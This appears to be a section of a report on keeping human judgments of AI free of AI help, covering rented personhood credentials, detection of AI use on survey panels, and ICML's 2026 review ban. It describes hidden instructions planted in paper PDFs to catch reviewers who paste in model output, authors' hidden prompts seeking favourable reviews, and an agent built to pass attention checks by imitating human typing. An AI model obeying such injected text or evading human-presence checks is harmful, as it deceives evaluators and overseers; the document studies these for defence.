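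Rental has happened on a large scale. Idena, a cryptocurrency network that began in 2019, asked all its members to solve puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could take the test twice. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that most of the hidden pools of accounts that soon emerged had a "puppeteer", who at best paid the members for proving periodically that they were unique. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, according to Porcelli's summary. Three controlled about 19%, according to a forum page on the study, *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*. The test had worked, in that the people were real and distinct, but they weren't making the decisions.

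People can also sell their credentials. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* covered reports that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register with World, then called Worldcoin. The Block reports that the company responded by adjusting its in-person sign-up process. The company had already explained in a blog post that a person can reclaim a World ID with a second Orb scan. This makes buying a World ID risky, because the seller can take it back, but it does little to prevent rental, since a renter needs the credential only briefly. The company acknowledged that its precautions did not provide complete protection.

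Repeated face checks, like those on Zoom, make both harder, because the attacker needs the enrolled person's face each time. But someone who willingly rents out their credential can still hold up the phone for the check, as can someone under pressure from an employer, a relative or a criminal gang, and the proof looks the same in every case. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states more generally that such guarantees hold only to the extent that the credential resists resale, sharing and automated use.

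Cryptographers have designed some ways to deter people from selling tokens. In one scheme, a buyer who receives a usable token can also steal the seller's secret. Another reveals the owner's identity after too many uses in one place. Porcelli notes that neither is a standard yet. Neither would deter a seller who trusts the buyer, or one who only casts a single vote as instructed.

### The price of a majority

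Public sources don't give a going rate for renting a credential. The nearest figure comes from a study of a marketplace on which AI agents hire people. Porcelli reports that the tasks there included credential fraud and getting around login checks, at a median payment of $25. Suppose a person will cast one vote on instruction for that amount. The cost then depends on what the attacker wants:

| Goal | Credentials to rent | Cost at $25 each |
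|---|---|---|
| A majority of the seats on a 500-person panel | 251 | $6,275 |
| More votes than 500 honest people in an open poll | 501 | $12,525 |
| Reversing a 55–45 result on a 500-person panel | 46 | $1,150 |

The attack in the last row needs the fewest seats because the attacker starts with the votes of everyone who already agrees. If the attacker controls 46 seats and the other 454 split 55% to 45% against the attacker's side, that side still wins by 250.3 votes to 249.7 on average.

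These sums leave out the work of finding and managing the renters, and the risk that one of them reveals the scheme. A panel that meets ten times, with a new face check each time, could cost ten times as much to rent. The price could also be far lower. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Spike as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million* repeats an allegation from April 2026 that verified World accounts were on sale for as little as fifty cents each, so 251 would cost about $126. This is one allegation on a cryptocurrency news site, and it concerns accounts that had passed an identity check, not necessarily an Orb scan.

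So a credential raises the cost of an attack from almost nothing to somewhere between a restaurant bill and the price of a used car. That is enough to discourage pranksters, but a company with billions of dollars at stake on a leaderboard could easily afford it.

Random selection adds more protection than a stricter scan would. Suppose the organiser draws the 500 seats from a pool of 100,000 verified people. An attacker who rents people before the draw needs about half the pool for an even chance of a majority, which would cost roughly $1.25 million. An attacker with 40% of the pool, the share Idena's 23 largest entities held in that network, would win a majority of the seats less than once in 100,000 draws. Reversing a 55–45 split is easier, because the attacker would need to rent only about 9,100 people, for $230,000. An attacker who learns who was drawn can go back to paying for 46 votes,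 so the organiser has to keep the names secret until the panel has finished.

None of these checks stops a verified panellist from asking a chatbot, which requires no attacker. Suppose 100 of 500 verified people copy their answers from the same chatbot, while the other 400 do as asked and make errors unrelated to anyone else's. If everyone errs equally often, the formula for the effective number of votes gives about 24, so the panel is worth about as much as 24 independent people. Detecting such copying is a separate problem from proving identity.

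### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that World encrypts the identity of those it scans so that the company can't read it, and quotes its product chief, Tiago Sada, as saying that "everything is open source and auditable". This design is a good reply to the fear that someone will track people from site to site. It doesn't answer the courts and regulators in Kenya and the Philippines, who objected to how the project obtained consent, and better encryption can't make up for paying people to consent. A related difficulty is that World offers to place Orbs in its clients' offices, where an employee may find it hard to refuse.

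The cryptography also protects only the credential, so a site can still recognise visitors by their network address or browser. People on a sensitive panel, such as one that judges a government's AI system, may stay silent if they merely suspect that someone can identify them.

Exclusion affects the quality of a check as well as its fairness. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and the Clear Human Web would shut out anyone without an EU wallet. Others will decline to enrol. Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, many of whom were sceptical of personhood credentials, partly because they did not know the risks of a new technology. Suppose 30% of a population refuses to enrol, and 60% of the refusers would judge an AI answer harmful, compared with 40% of everyone else. Across the whole population, 46% would judge the answer harmful, but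 a panel of verified people will report 40%, however large it is.

Ide and Sharma's interviewees also saw benefits, such as fairer surveys and online games. Their suggestions included regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of issuers. The first two would make credentials harder to lend, but they would also require more scans and create more chances to be locked out. Twenty-three interviews can show what worries people but not how many would refuse. An organiser can limit these problems by offering another way in, such as a staff appointment, and checking that nobody uses both.

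Issuers hold the most power. In Porcelli's design, a state can stop a person from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and they recommend multiple issuers, outside audits and keeping as little data as possible. Open-source code lets outsiders inspect the software, but it doesn't let them check whether every entry on the list belongs to a real person.

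For checks on AI, the issuer's interests also matter, because an issuer that can add invented people can fill a panel with them for free. The IEEE standard's tests of managerial and financial independence were written for software checkers, but they apply equally well to issuers. World's co-founder runs OpenAI, whose models compete for top places in public rankings. That isn't evidence of abuse, but an organisation that ranks those models should use an issuer with no stake in the result, or a smaller panel of people whom its own staff have met.

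## Proving that the person worked without AI

A credential can show that a panellist is a real and distinct person, but they can still paste every question into a chatbot. An organisation can't observe the absence of AI directly, so it can only look for traces of AI use in the text, the keyboard activity, the screen and the room. This table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest. Proctoring means supervising people while they work.

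| Method | What it observes | How people get round it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | What people report about their own work | They lie, or don't think of what they did as using AI | Almost nothing |
| Text detectors | The style of written answers | They reword the answer or ask the model for a plainer style | Little money, but some false accusations |
| Keystroke and timing records | Pasting, typing rhythm, switching windows | They retype from another device or use software that imitates typing | Little money and some privacy |
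| Tasks that agents fail | Whether whoever does the task has human abilities | A person does the task and AI does the rest | A minute per person, and the exclusion of some disabled people |
| Remote proctoring | The face, the screen and part of the room | They get help from outside the camera's view | A supervisor's time, and filming in people's homes |
| A supervised room without devices | The whole session | They hide a device, see the questions early or bribe the supervisor | Travel, rent, staff and a less varied panel |

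Most of the evidence comes from paid online surveys. In these, a person may ask a chatbot for help, or an agent (a program in which a model operates the browser) may complete the whole survey. Several methods catch agents but miss people who use chatbots.

### A promise

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two marketplaces for paid online work in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. These were 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

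They then asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and flagged none of them. That is encouraging, but a group of 50 could contain no cases even if the true rate were almost 6%, and the drop from four cases could be chance. Other researchers have had less success. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to.

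Asking people afterwards is no more reliable. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific denied using AI, including the five whom the researchers had flagged across three versions of the survey. It is still worth having people promise not to use AI, because the promise makes the rule clear. Some people don't think of translation or polishing as using AI until somebody tells them.

### Text detectors

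A text detector uses the wording of an answer to estimate how likely it is that a model wrote it. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) measured how often such detectors wrongly flag human-written answers, using responses to four surveys conducted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers asked several language models which answers were AI-written. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly flagged 6% on average, and GPT-4 flagged 42%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate ranged from 1% to 14% between surveys, so a detector's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another.

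Suppose 50 of 500 panellists used AI, and a detector flags 80% of them and 6% of the rest. It will flag 40 people who used AI and 27 who didn't, so two in five flags are wrong. If it flagged 42% of the rest, it would wrongly flag 189 people.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, in which they had models answer the survey questions and looked for near-copies among the real responses. At the strictest setting, the method flagged only 0.2% of the answers from 2021 and 2.1% of those from 2023 and 2024. It rarely flags human answers by mistake, but it probably misses most AI use, because a slightly different prompt can produce a different answer.

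Longer texts give detectors more evidence. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) scores all of one person's answers together because some signs of AI use, such as how much the answers vary in length, don't appear in any single answer. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues compared nine agent set-ups with 3,242 people and found that written answers distinguished agents from people much better than timing or self-ratings did. But they hadn't trained the agents to write like survey participants, which a determined cheat could do.

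Tools that detect AI-written text are little help with many checks on AI, because the person only picks the better of two answers and writes nothing. An organisation can ask for a written reason, but a sentence or two is too short for reliable detection.

### Keystroke and timing records

A web page can record what people type and paste and when they switch to another window. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who either copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open question. They could not confirm who had used AI, so their figures of 8% for Prolific and 84% for MTurk are estimates. With about 50 people in each group, the ranges are also wide, at roughly 2% to 19% for Prolific and 70% to 93% for MTurk.

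Speed is a poor signal of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026) surveyed researchers about AI use among their paid participants. Of the 44 who had noticed it, 28 had taken unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes, compared with six, although that difference could be due to chance.

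Blocking copy and paste was not a clear improvement either. When Xu and Malkin tried this on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also got useless answers from 29% of participants, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. About 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had disabled the recording.

Stricter rules can catch some programs that insert text without pasting it. *data quality hub*, a website that tracks the quality of survey platforms, counts an answer as typed only if the text never jumps by more than 50 characters without keystrokes. A separate test requires a typical gap of more than 75 milliseconds between keystrokes. A person who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it passes both tests.

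Xu and Malkin doubt that many people would retype a chatbot's answer, because that takes as long as writing their own. This is reasonable for essay questions, but a rater who only has to choose between two answers can read the chatbot's choice on a phone and click once. Their keystrokes and mouse movements would still be human. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns about cases like this, in which AI shapes the judgment but the data still look human.

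### Tasks that people pass and agents fail

Survey designers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", to catch careless people, but these checks no longer stop AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It moved the mouse like a person and typed letter by letter, with typos and corrections. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17.

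The agent also played a consistent character. When Westwood asked it for the capitals of US states, it got 96% right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% right when playing someone who had not finished high school.

Such an agent doesn't need a leading model. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three small models that run on a single well-equipped computer. All three passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages every time. The survey's web code helped them by labelling the possible answers in a form that a program can read.

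Newer tests use tasks that are hard for models. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes six questions that target weaknesses in how models process images. The questions caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while ordinary attention checks caught 2.3%. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hides a number in a video so that people can see it only through its motion. Other researchers examine how someone performs a task as well as the result. *CogArena* (2026) found that agents can complete a psychology experiment without reproducing the patterns that people reliably show in it.

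All these tests can go out of date as models improve. Combining tests helps if they fail on different agents. Rilla and colleagues ran each of their nine set-ups 40 times, and no single test caught all nine. An instruction hidden in the page's code caught five of them every time but missed the other four in every run. A record of pasting caught two of those four every time, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks, caught the remaining two, so the three tests together would have caught every run. However, that combination is easy to pick once the results are known, and a new agent might get past all three tests.

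Cost won't deter many cheats. Participants earned £0.75, about a dollar, for taking the same survey. Three of the nine agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, and five of the others cost between $0.04 and $0.60 per survey.

### What a video check achieves

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one test, a short video shows four numbers one after another, and the participant types them. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of people and 17% of agents pass it.

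How clean a panel is after this check depends on how many agents it had before. If p is the share of agents at the start, then

share of agents afterwards = 0.17p / (0.17p + 0.98(1 − p))

Suppose 500 accounts apply and half are agents. About 42 of the 250 agents and 245 of the 250 people pass, so agents make up 15% of those who remain. The last column of this table shows the result if agents improved enough to pass 60% of the time.

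| Agents before the check | Agents afterwards, if 17% of them pass | Agents afterwards, if 60% of them pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 13% |
| 50% | 15% | 38% |

So the check works well on a panel that is already fairly clean, but it can't fix a very bad one. Repeating it may not help much, because agents that can read one video can probably read the next.

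The share of accounts that are agents also affects how to treat people who fail. If 5% of 500 accounts are agents, the check rejects about 21 agents and 10 people. If 1% are agents, it rejects about 4 agents and 10 people, so most of the rejected accounts belong to people. An organisation shouldn't refuse to pay someone because of one failed check, and it needs an alternative for people who can't see the video.

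Above all, the check tests for presence. A person who types the four numbers and then asks a chatbot for every answer will pass.

### How common AI use is on survey panels

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat by treating three things as one: people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that stay on a panel undetected without human involvement. They think Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey. To stay on a well-run panel, an agent would also have to pass identity checks, build a believable history and avoid behaving like other fake accounts. They also object that Westwood did not release the agent's code, so nobody else can test it.

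The reply discloses that two of its five authors have ties to Prolific, which sells access to survey participants. Andrew Gordon works there, and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. Neither fact makes the reply's argument wrong, and its distinction between what agents can do and how often people use them is sound.

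The same two people co-wrote the largest study that supports their side. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the agents they detected looked more like scripted bots than language models.

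Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded this study and built its detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. In a pilot, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people. But a tool that wrongly flags 2% of people could also get all 124 right by luck, so false alarms alone could explain the 1% on the better platforms. The pilot also included only five agents, so it doesn't show whether the tool catches different ones.

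*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless people rather than AI, since people probably pay more attention when a researcher is in the room. Nobody has reconciled the two studies, but both found large differences between platforms, as Xu and Malkin did. An organisation that recruits online should therefore choose its platform before it chooses a detector.

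The dispute about agents matters less for a human-only check, because people can use AI themselves. Xu and Malkin found no agents in their survey but suspected most MTurk participants of using AI. Gordon and colleagues also found signs that people were using language models, particularly on difficult or open-ended questions.

### Remote proctoring and examination bodies

A remote proctor watches the participant through a camera and usually sees their screen too. Of the methods in the table that can catch a real person reading from a phone, remote proctoring is the weakest, and it can do so only if the phone is in view. A second computer, a helper in the room or a small earpiece can all stay out of sight. Asking people to explain their answers aloud makes copying harder, since someone who has only seen a verdict may struggle to defend it. But recording people at home intrudes on their privacy,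 and some don't have a quiet room or a good connection.

A brief identity check is much weaker than continuous monitoring. Prolific asks participants without warning for a live video selfie, gives them an hour to respond, and compares the selfie with their identity document. The check shows who holds the account but not how that person answers questions.

Examination bodies have much more experience with people who want to cheat, and two large ones have moved away from remote testing. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which introduced remote exams during the pandemic, announced in December 2025 that it would end them from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were advancing faster than the safeguards against them.

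The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, the main entrance test for American law schools, announced a similar change starting in August 2026. It kept exceptions for some medical needs and for people who would have extreme difficulty reaching a test centre. The council was concerned about test security in general, including organised attempts to steal and share questions. In 2025 it had already decided to suspend online testing in mainland China because of organised cheating.

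These decisions are evidence that remote proctoring is hard to secure against people with a lot to gain from cheating. A career can depend on an accountancy exam, whereas a rater who earns $20 for an hour's work has little reason to buy a hidden earpiece. Remote proctoring may therefore be good enough for routine ratings, but it is less suitable when a company's product launch depends on the result, because someone other than the rater may then be willing to pay for the cheating.

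### A proctored panel for AI evaluation

A supervised room is the strongest option because the supervisor controls what enters it. An organisation that wanted to audit an AI judge this way could proceed as follows:

1. *Write down which tools people may use.* A dictionary, a calculator or an offline copy of the relevant law may be fine. A search engine is not, because many now show AI-written answers.
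2. *Recruit in two stages.* Celebi and colleagues recommend giving a broad group a first task and inviting back only those who produce good data. The first task should not reward agreement with AI, or the panel will consist of people who think like the model.
3. *Keep the questions secret until the session.* Someone who sees them the day before can ask a chatbot at home and remember the answers.
4. *Check identities at the door and store all devices.* This includes watches, earbuds and smart glasses. People who need a hearing aid or a screen reader should get an approved one or a separate room.
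5. *Use paper or computers without a network connection.* Neighbours should get the questions in different orders.
6. *Choose supervisors who don't work for the AI's developer* and who don't know what the AI answered.
7. *Have people write a short reason for each judgment before they leave.* Reviewers can later use the reasons to find out why people and the AI disagreed.

Suppose the organisation wants three people to judge each of 150 answers, at five minutes per judgment. That is 37.5 hours of work, or just under four hours each for ten people. Paying each person for four hours at $50 an hour costs $2,000. Two supervisors, a room and travel might add $1,000. At these assumed prices, supervision raises the cost by half, which is affordable for an important audit but not for a million routine ratings.

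In-person testing also narrows the panel. Gordon told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person studies alone would be "extremely regressive", because their participants are typically less diverse. People who live near one test centre are poorly placed to judge whether an answer would offend readers in twenty countries. Using several small rooms in different places would help, but it would cost more.

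An organisation could also use a small supervised group to measure AI use in a large online one. It would randomly assign recruits to the two groups, give both the same questions and count how often each agrees with a popular chatbot. If the supervised group agrees with it on 65% of the questions and the online group on 80%, and those who copy always give the chatbot's answer, the share c of online answers that people copied satisfies

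0.65(1 − c) + c = 0.80

which gives c ≈ 43%. This doesn't identify anyone, so it avoids false accusations. It will give a wrong answer if people use several chatbots that disagree, or if the room itself changes how people judge.

Outsiders still have to trust the supervisors. To check on them, the organisation can let an independent observer visit sessions without warning. If the supervisors break the rules in a fifth of the sessions, an observer who visits 14 at random and notices every breach has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. The organisation can also test the supervisors by secretly asking a few participants to smuggle in a phone and counting how many get caught.

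### What no proctor can see

A supervisor can confirm that nobody used AI during a session, but the participants may have used it every day for the past two years. Rilla, Werner and colleagues call the effects of such earlier use "residual spillover". They cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared, and an experiment in which brief use of a language model reduced the variety of people's ideas and hurt their later unaided work.

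Suppose ten lawyers judge whether an AI was right to call a contract clause standard. If most of them learned what is standard by asking the same AI, they may repeat its mistakes from memory. Their errors are then not independent of the AI's, even though ten different people are present and working unaided.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect AI to be involved. A rater who suspects that a model wrote an answer may mark it more harshly, or may avoid chatbot-like phrases in their own explanation. A strict search for devices could make this worse by reminding people of AI just before they start.

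New questions stop people from recalling a chatbot's verdict on a particular case, but not from applying general habits they picked up from AI. Recruiting people who rarely use AI might avoid this problem, but such people are becoming harder to find and may differ in other ways, such as age or profession. An organisation can at least ask panellists how much they use AI and compare the mistakes of heavy and light users who are about equally accurate. If heavy users share more of the model's mistakes, they may have picked up habits from AI, or they may have chosen to use it because they already agreed with it.

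## Peer review under a rule against AI

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a human-only rule on a far larger scale than the survey studies. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which select papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each paper, score it and describe its strengths and weaknesses. ICML received 24,661 papers, and 17,886 people reviewed them without supervision. The organisers told most of these reviewers not to use AI, hid a trap in the papers to detect AI use, and rejected the reviewers' own papers if it caught them.

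### Two policies

ICML offered two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or write the review.

The organisers chose this design because researchers disagreed about allowing AI in reviews. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a small survey of 74 people, in which about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to allow AI.

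Authors could require Policy A, the ban, for their paper if they were willing to review under it themselves, and 29% did. Among reviewers, 16% chose A, 34% chose B and half accepted either. Each reviewer then got one policy for all their papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of reviewers ended up under Policy A. Nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow A, so the reviewers who worked under the ban had accepted it.

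### The hidden phrases

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how they looked for violations:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF file that a person would not see but a model would read. It told the model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the reviews for the two phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had merely noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

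The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer is very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of even one false flag across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A at 0.0001, or about 1 in 500 million for each review. A text detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews could have produced hundreds of false accusations.

The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the flagged reviewers had been nominated this way. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

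### Why the count is a minimum

The method mainly catches people who give the PDF to a model and paste its answer into the review. It misses anyone who rewrites the answer, removes the instruction, or asks the model for an opinion and then writes the review themselves. Some models also ignore the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 1,000 pasted ones, even if nobody had edited out a phrase.

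The method also works less well once people know about it, and it was public for almost the whole review period. A reviewer can search the file for hidden text or give the model screenshots instead of the file. Some reviewers told Kim, Deng and colleagues that the method was "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it.

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after the conference. Of 732 respondents who said they had been under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had caught, almost 5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. If the respondents were typical, ICML caught about one in six rule-breakers. That estimate is rough because fewer than a tenth of reviewers responded.

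A text detector suggested even more AI use. It classified only 52% of a sample of reviews for Policy A papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers. But detectors make mistakes, and Policy A tolerated grammar checkers, which can also change the text.

Some of this use did little harm to the check. Among all reviewers who used a model, 74% used it to polish their own writing, which needn't affect a judgment they have already made. Two thirds used it to understand the paper, which is riskier because if the model misreads it, they could too. One respondent admitted that a model had sometimes influenced the final judgment.

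### The dispute over hidden instructions

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with any language model it hasn't approved. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from two reviewers, Sören Auer and Sara Atito.

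Auer argues that traps presuming bad faith damage the trust peer review depends on. He also says he initially rejected a paper because of such a trap. After converting the paper to a Word document, he saw the instruction and assumed the authors had put it there to manipulate reviewers. He reversed the decision only after finding an instruction in a second paper. Atito objects that the method blames reviewers for wider problems in peer review and won't solve them.

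Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, calls hidden instructions "viable and feasible" and says researchers overwhelmingly supported them. He reports that people were tired of reviewers who pasted AI-written reviews without making any effort.

Auer's mistake was understandable, because some authors do hide instructions that ask for a favourable review. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, ICML's 2025 organisers called this misconduct but considered instructions that detect AI use acceptable. The organisers' instructions, unlike the authors', are meant only to mark a review as AI-written, not to change its verdict. *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, suggests that such marks "might be the most ethical defense" against AI-written reviews.

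On balance, the method seems justified if reviewers have agreed to the ban and know that the organisers may test for violations. Telling them in advance would have prevented Auer's mistake, although it would also help cheats. NeurIPS's phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. ICML's random pairs of phrases protect honest reviewers much better.

### What the ban changed

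Kim, Deng and colleagues also ran a randomised trial. From the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, they moved a random 10% to Policy A. This made almost no difference to the results:

| | Moved to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

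The senior researchers who oversaw the reviews rated those written under Policy B slightly higher, perhaps partly because those reviews were longer. A second comparison, with randomised reviewers and 940 papers that had reviews from both groups, found no difference in scores or rated quality.

The trial compared rules rather than actual use, so its results can't rule out an effect of AI help on judgment. Among the randomised reviewers, the detector classified 48% of reviews under Policy A and 35% under Policy B as human-written, so the ban may have changed how people wrote only about 13 in every 100 reviews. The 95% range for the difference in scores extends to about 0.07 points. If a difference of that size came entirely from those 13 reviews, AI help would have raised each one's score by about half a point.

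The two groups could have made different mistakes even if their average scores were identical. The trial couldn't measure mistakes because nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance. Policy B also told reviewers to form their own judgments, so the trial didn't compare human judgment with AI judgment.

### Leniency towards AI-assisted papers

Since AI judges sometimes favour answers that resemble their own, reviewers who use AI might favour papers written with AI. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this bias in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They estimated from word choice whether each text had AI help.

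At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews at first seemed to favor AI-assisted papers, as suspected. On a ten-point scale, they scored papers without detected AI help 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, so AI-assisted papers appeared to get an extra 0.38 points.

Most of this extra leniency disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, leaving a difference of 0.10 points that could be due to chance. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest-scoring group and 2.2% of the highest.

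General leniency is still a problem, because peer review exists to separate good papers from bad ones. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. People who used AI distinguished between papers much better. Newer systems also do better than GPT-4o. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a system running GPT-5.5 reviewed pairs of one very strong and one very weak paper, and it made more criticisms of the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. Borderline papers would be harder to tell apart.

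### What people and AI reviewers notice

The best evidence for keeping human reviewers comes from the content of reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

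The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. On correctness alone, the best human reviewers did better, at 92% compared with 82% to 86% for the AI reviewers.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism with every criticism of the same paper by another reviewer and counted how often the two made the same point:

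- Two AI reviewers: 21% of pairs.
- A person and an AI reviewer: 5%.
- Two people: 3%.

About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and most of these were correct. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the points that people made, and 59% of the people's best points, so a journal that replaced its human reviewers with these models would have lost about two fifths of its most useful human criticisms.

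The scientists' comments help explain the difference. AI reviewers often didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing information that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, usually keep internal. But AI reviewers also read the papers' code, and one scientist admitted rarely having time to do that.

Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, so three of them together made about 13 per paper, compared with about 25 from people. An AI judge also decided which criticisms matched, although it agreed with people on 93% of a test set. Low overlap between people isn't always good, since it can reflect inconsistency. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of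 the papers that the other accepted.

Tests with planted errors also show that AI reviewers often miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues put known errors into papers and ran one review system with six different models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors, and the six together caught 83.3%. If the models had missed errors independently, their individual rates imply that less than 1% of the errors would have escaped all six. About 17% did, which is roughly 24 times as many.

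People would not necessarily catch those errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. So the reason to use human reviewers is the different points they raise, and the case for them is weak when errors take hours of careful checking to find.

A conference can also allow both human and AI reviews but keep them separate. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI, a general AI conference, gave every main-track paper one labelled AI review. The label lets readers see which judgments came from AI, but human reviewers' judgments stay unaided only if they write their own reviews before reading the AI review.

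NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that tests AI help more directly than ICML's did. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work without AI, to use a model freely, or to use one with structured guidance. The conference records every exchange with its own model, and the people who rate the reviews don't know which method each reviewer used. NeurIPS has not reported results. Volunteers assigned to work without AI could still secretly use another chatbot, and ratings of reviews are a poor substitute for counting the errors that reviewers catch.

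### Lessons for other human-only checks

Consent made ICML's ban easier to defend but didn't guarantee compliance. Reviewers who preferred the ban were probably more likely to comply. The detector classified 59% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for Policy A, and 47% among those who would have accepted either policy. An organisation should therefore recruit people who want to work unaided, and check that they aren't an unusual group.

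Random assignment let ICML measure the effect of its rule. Other organisations could do the same by randomly sending some cases to unaided people and others to people with AI. They should also plant errors in the cases, because ICML's comparison lacked known right answers. They can't rely on hidden phrases to detect AI use when a rater only picks the better of two answers. They could instead hide an instruction for a model to choose an obviously bad answer, but nobody has tested this on such a panel, and it would fail if the rater gave the model a photograph of the screen.

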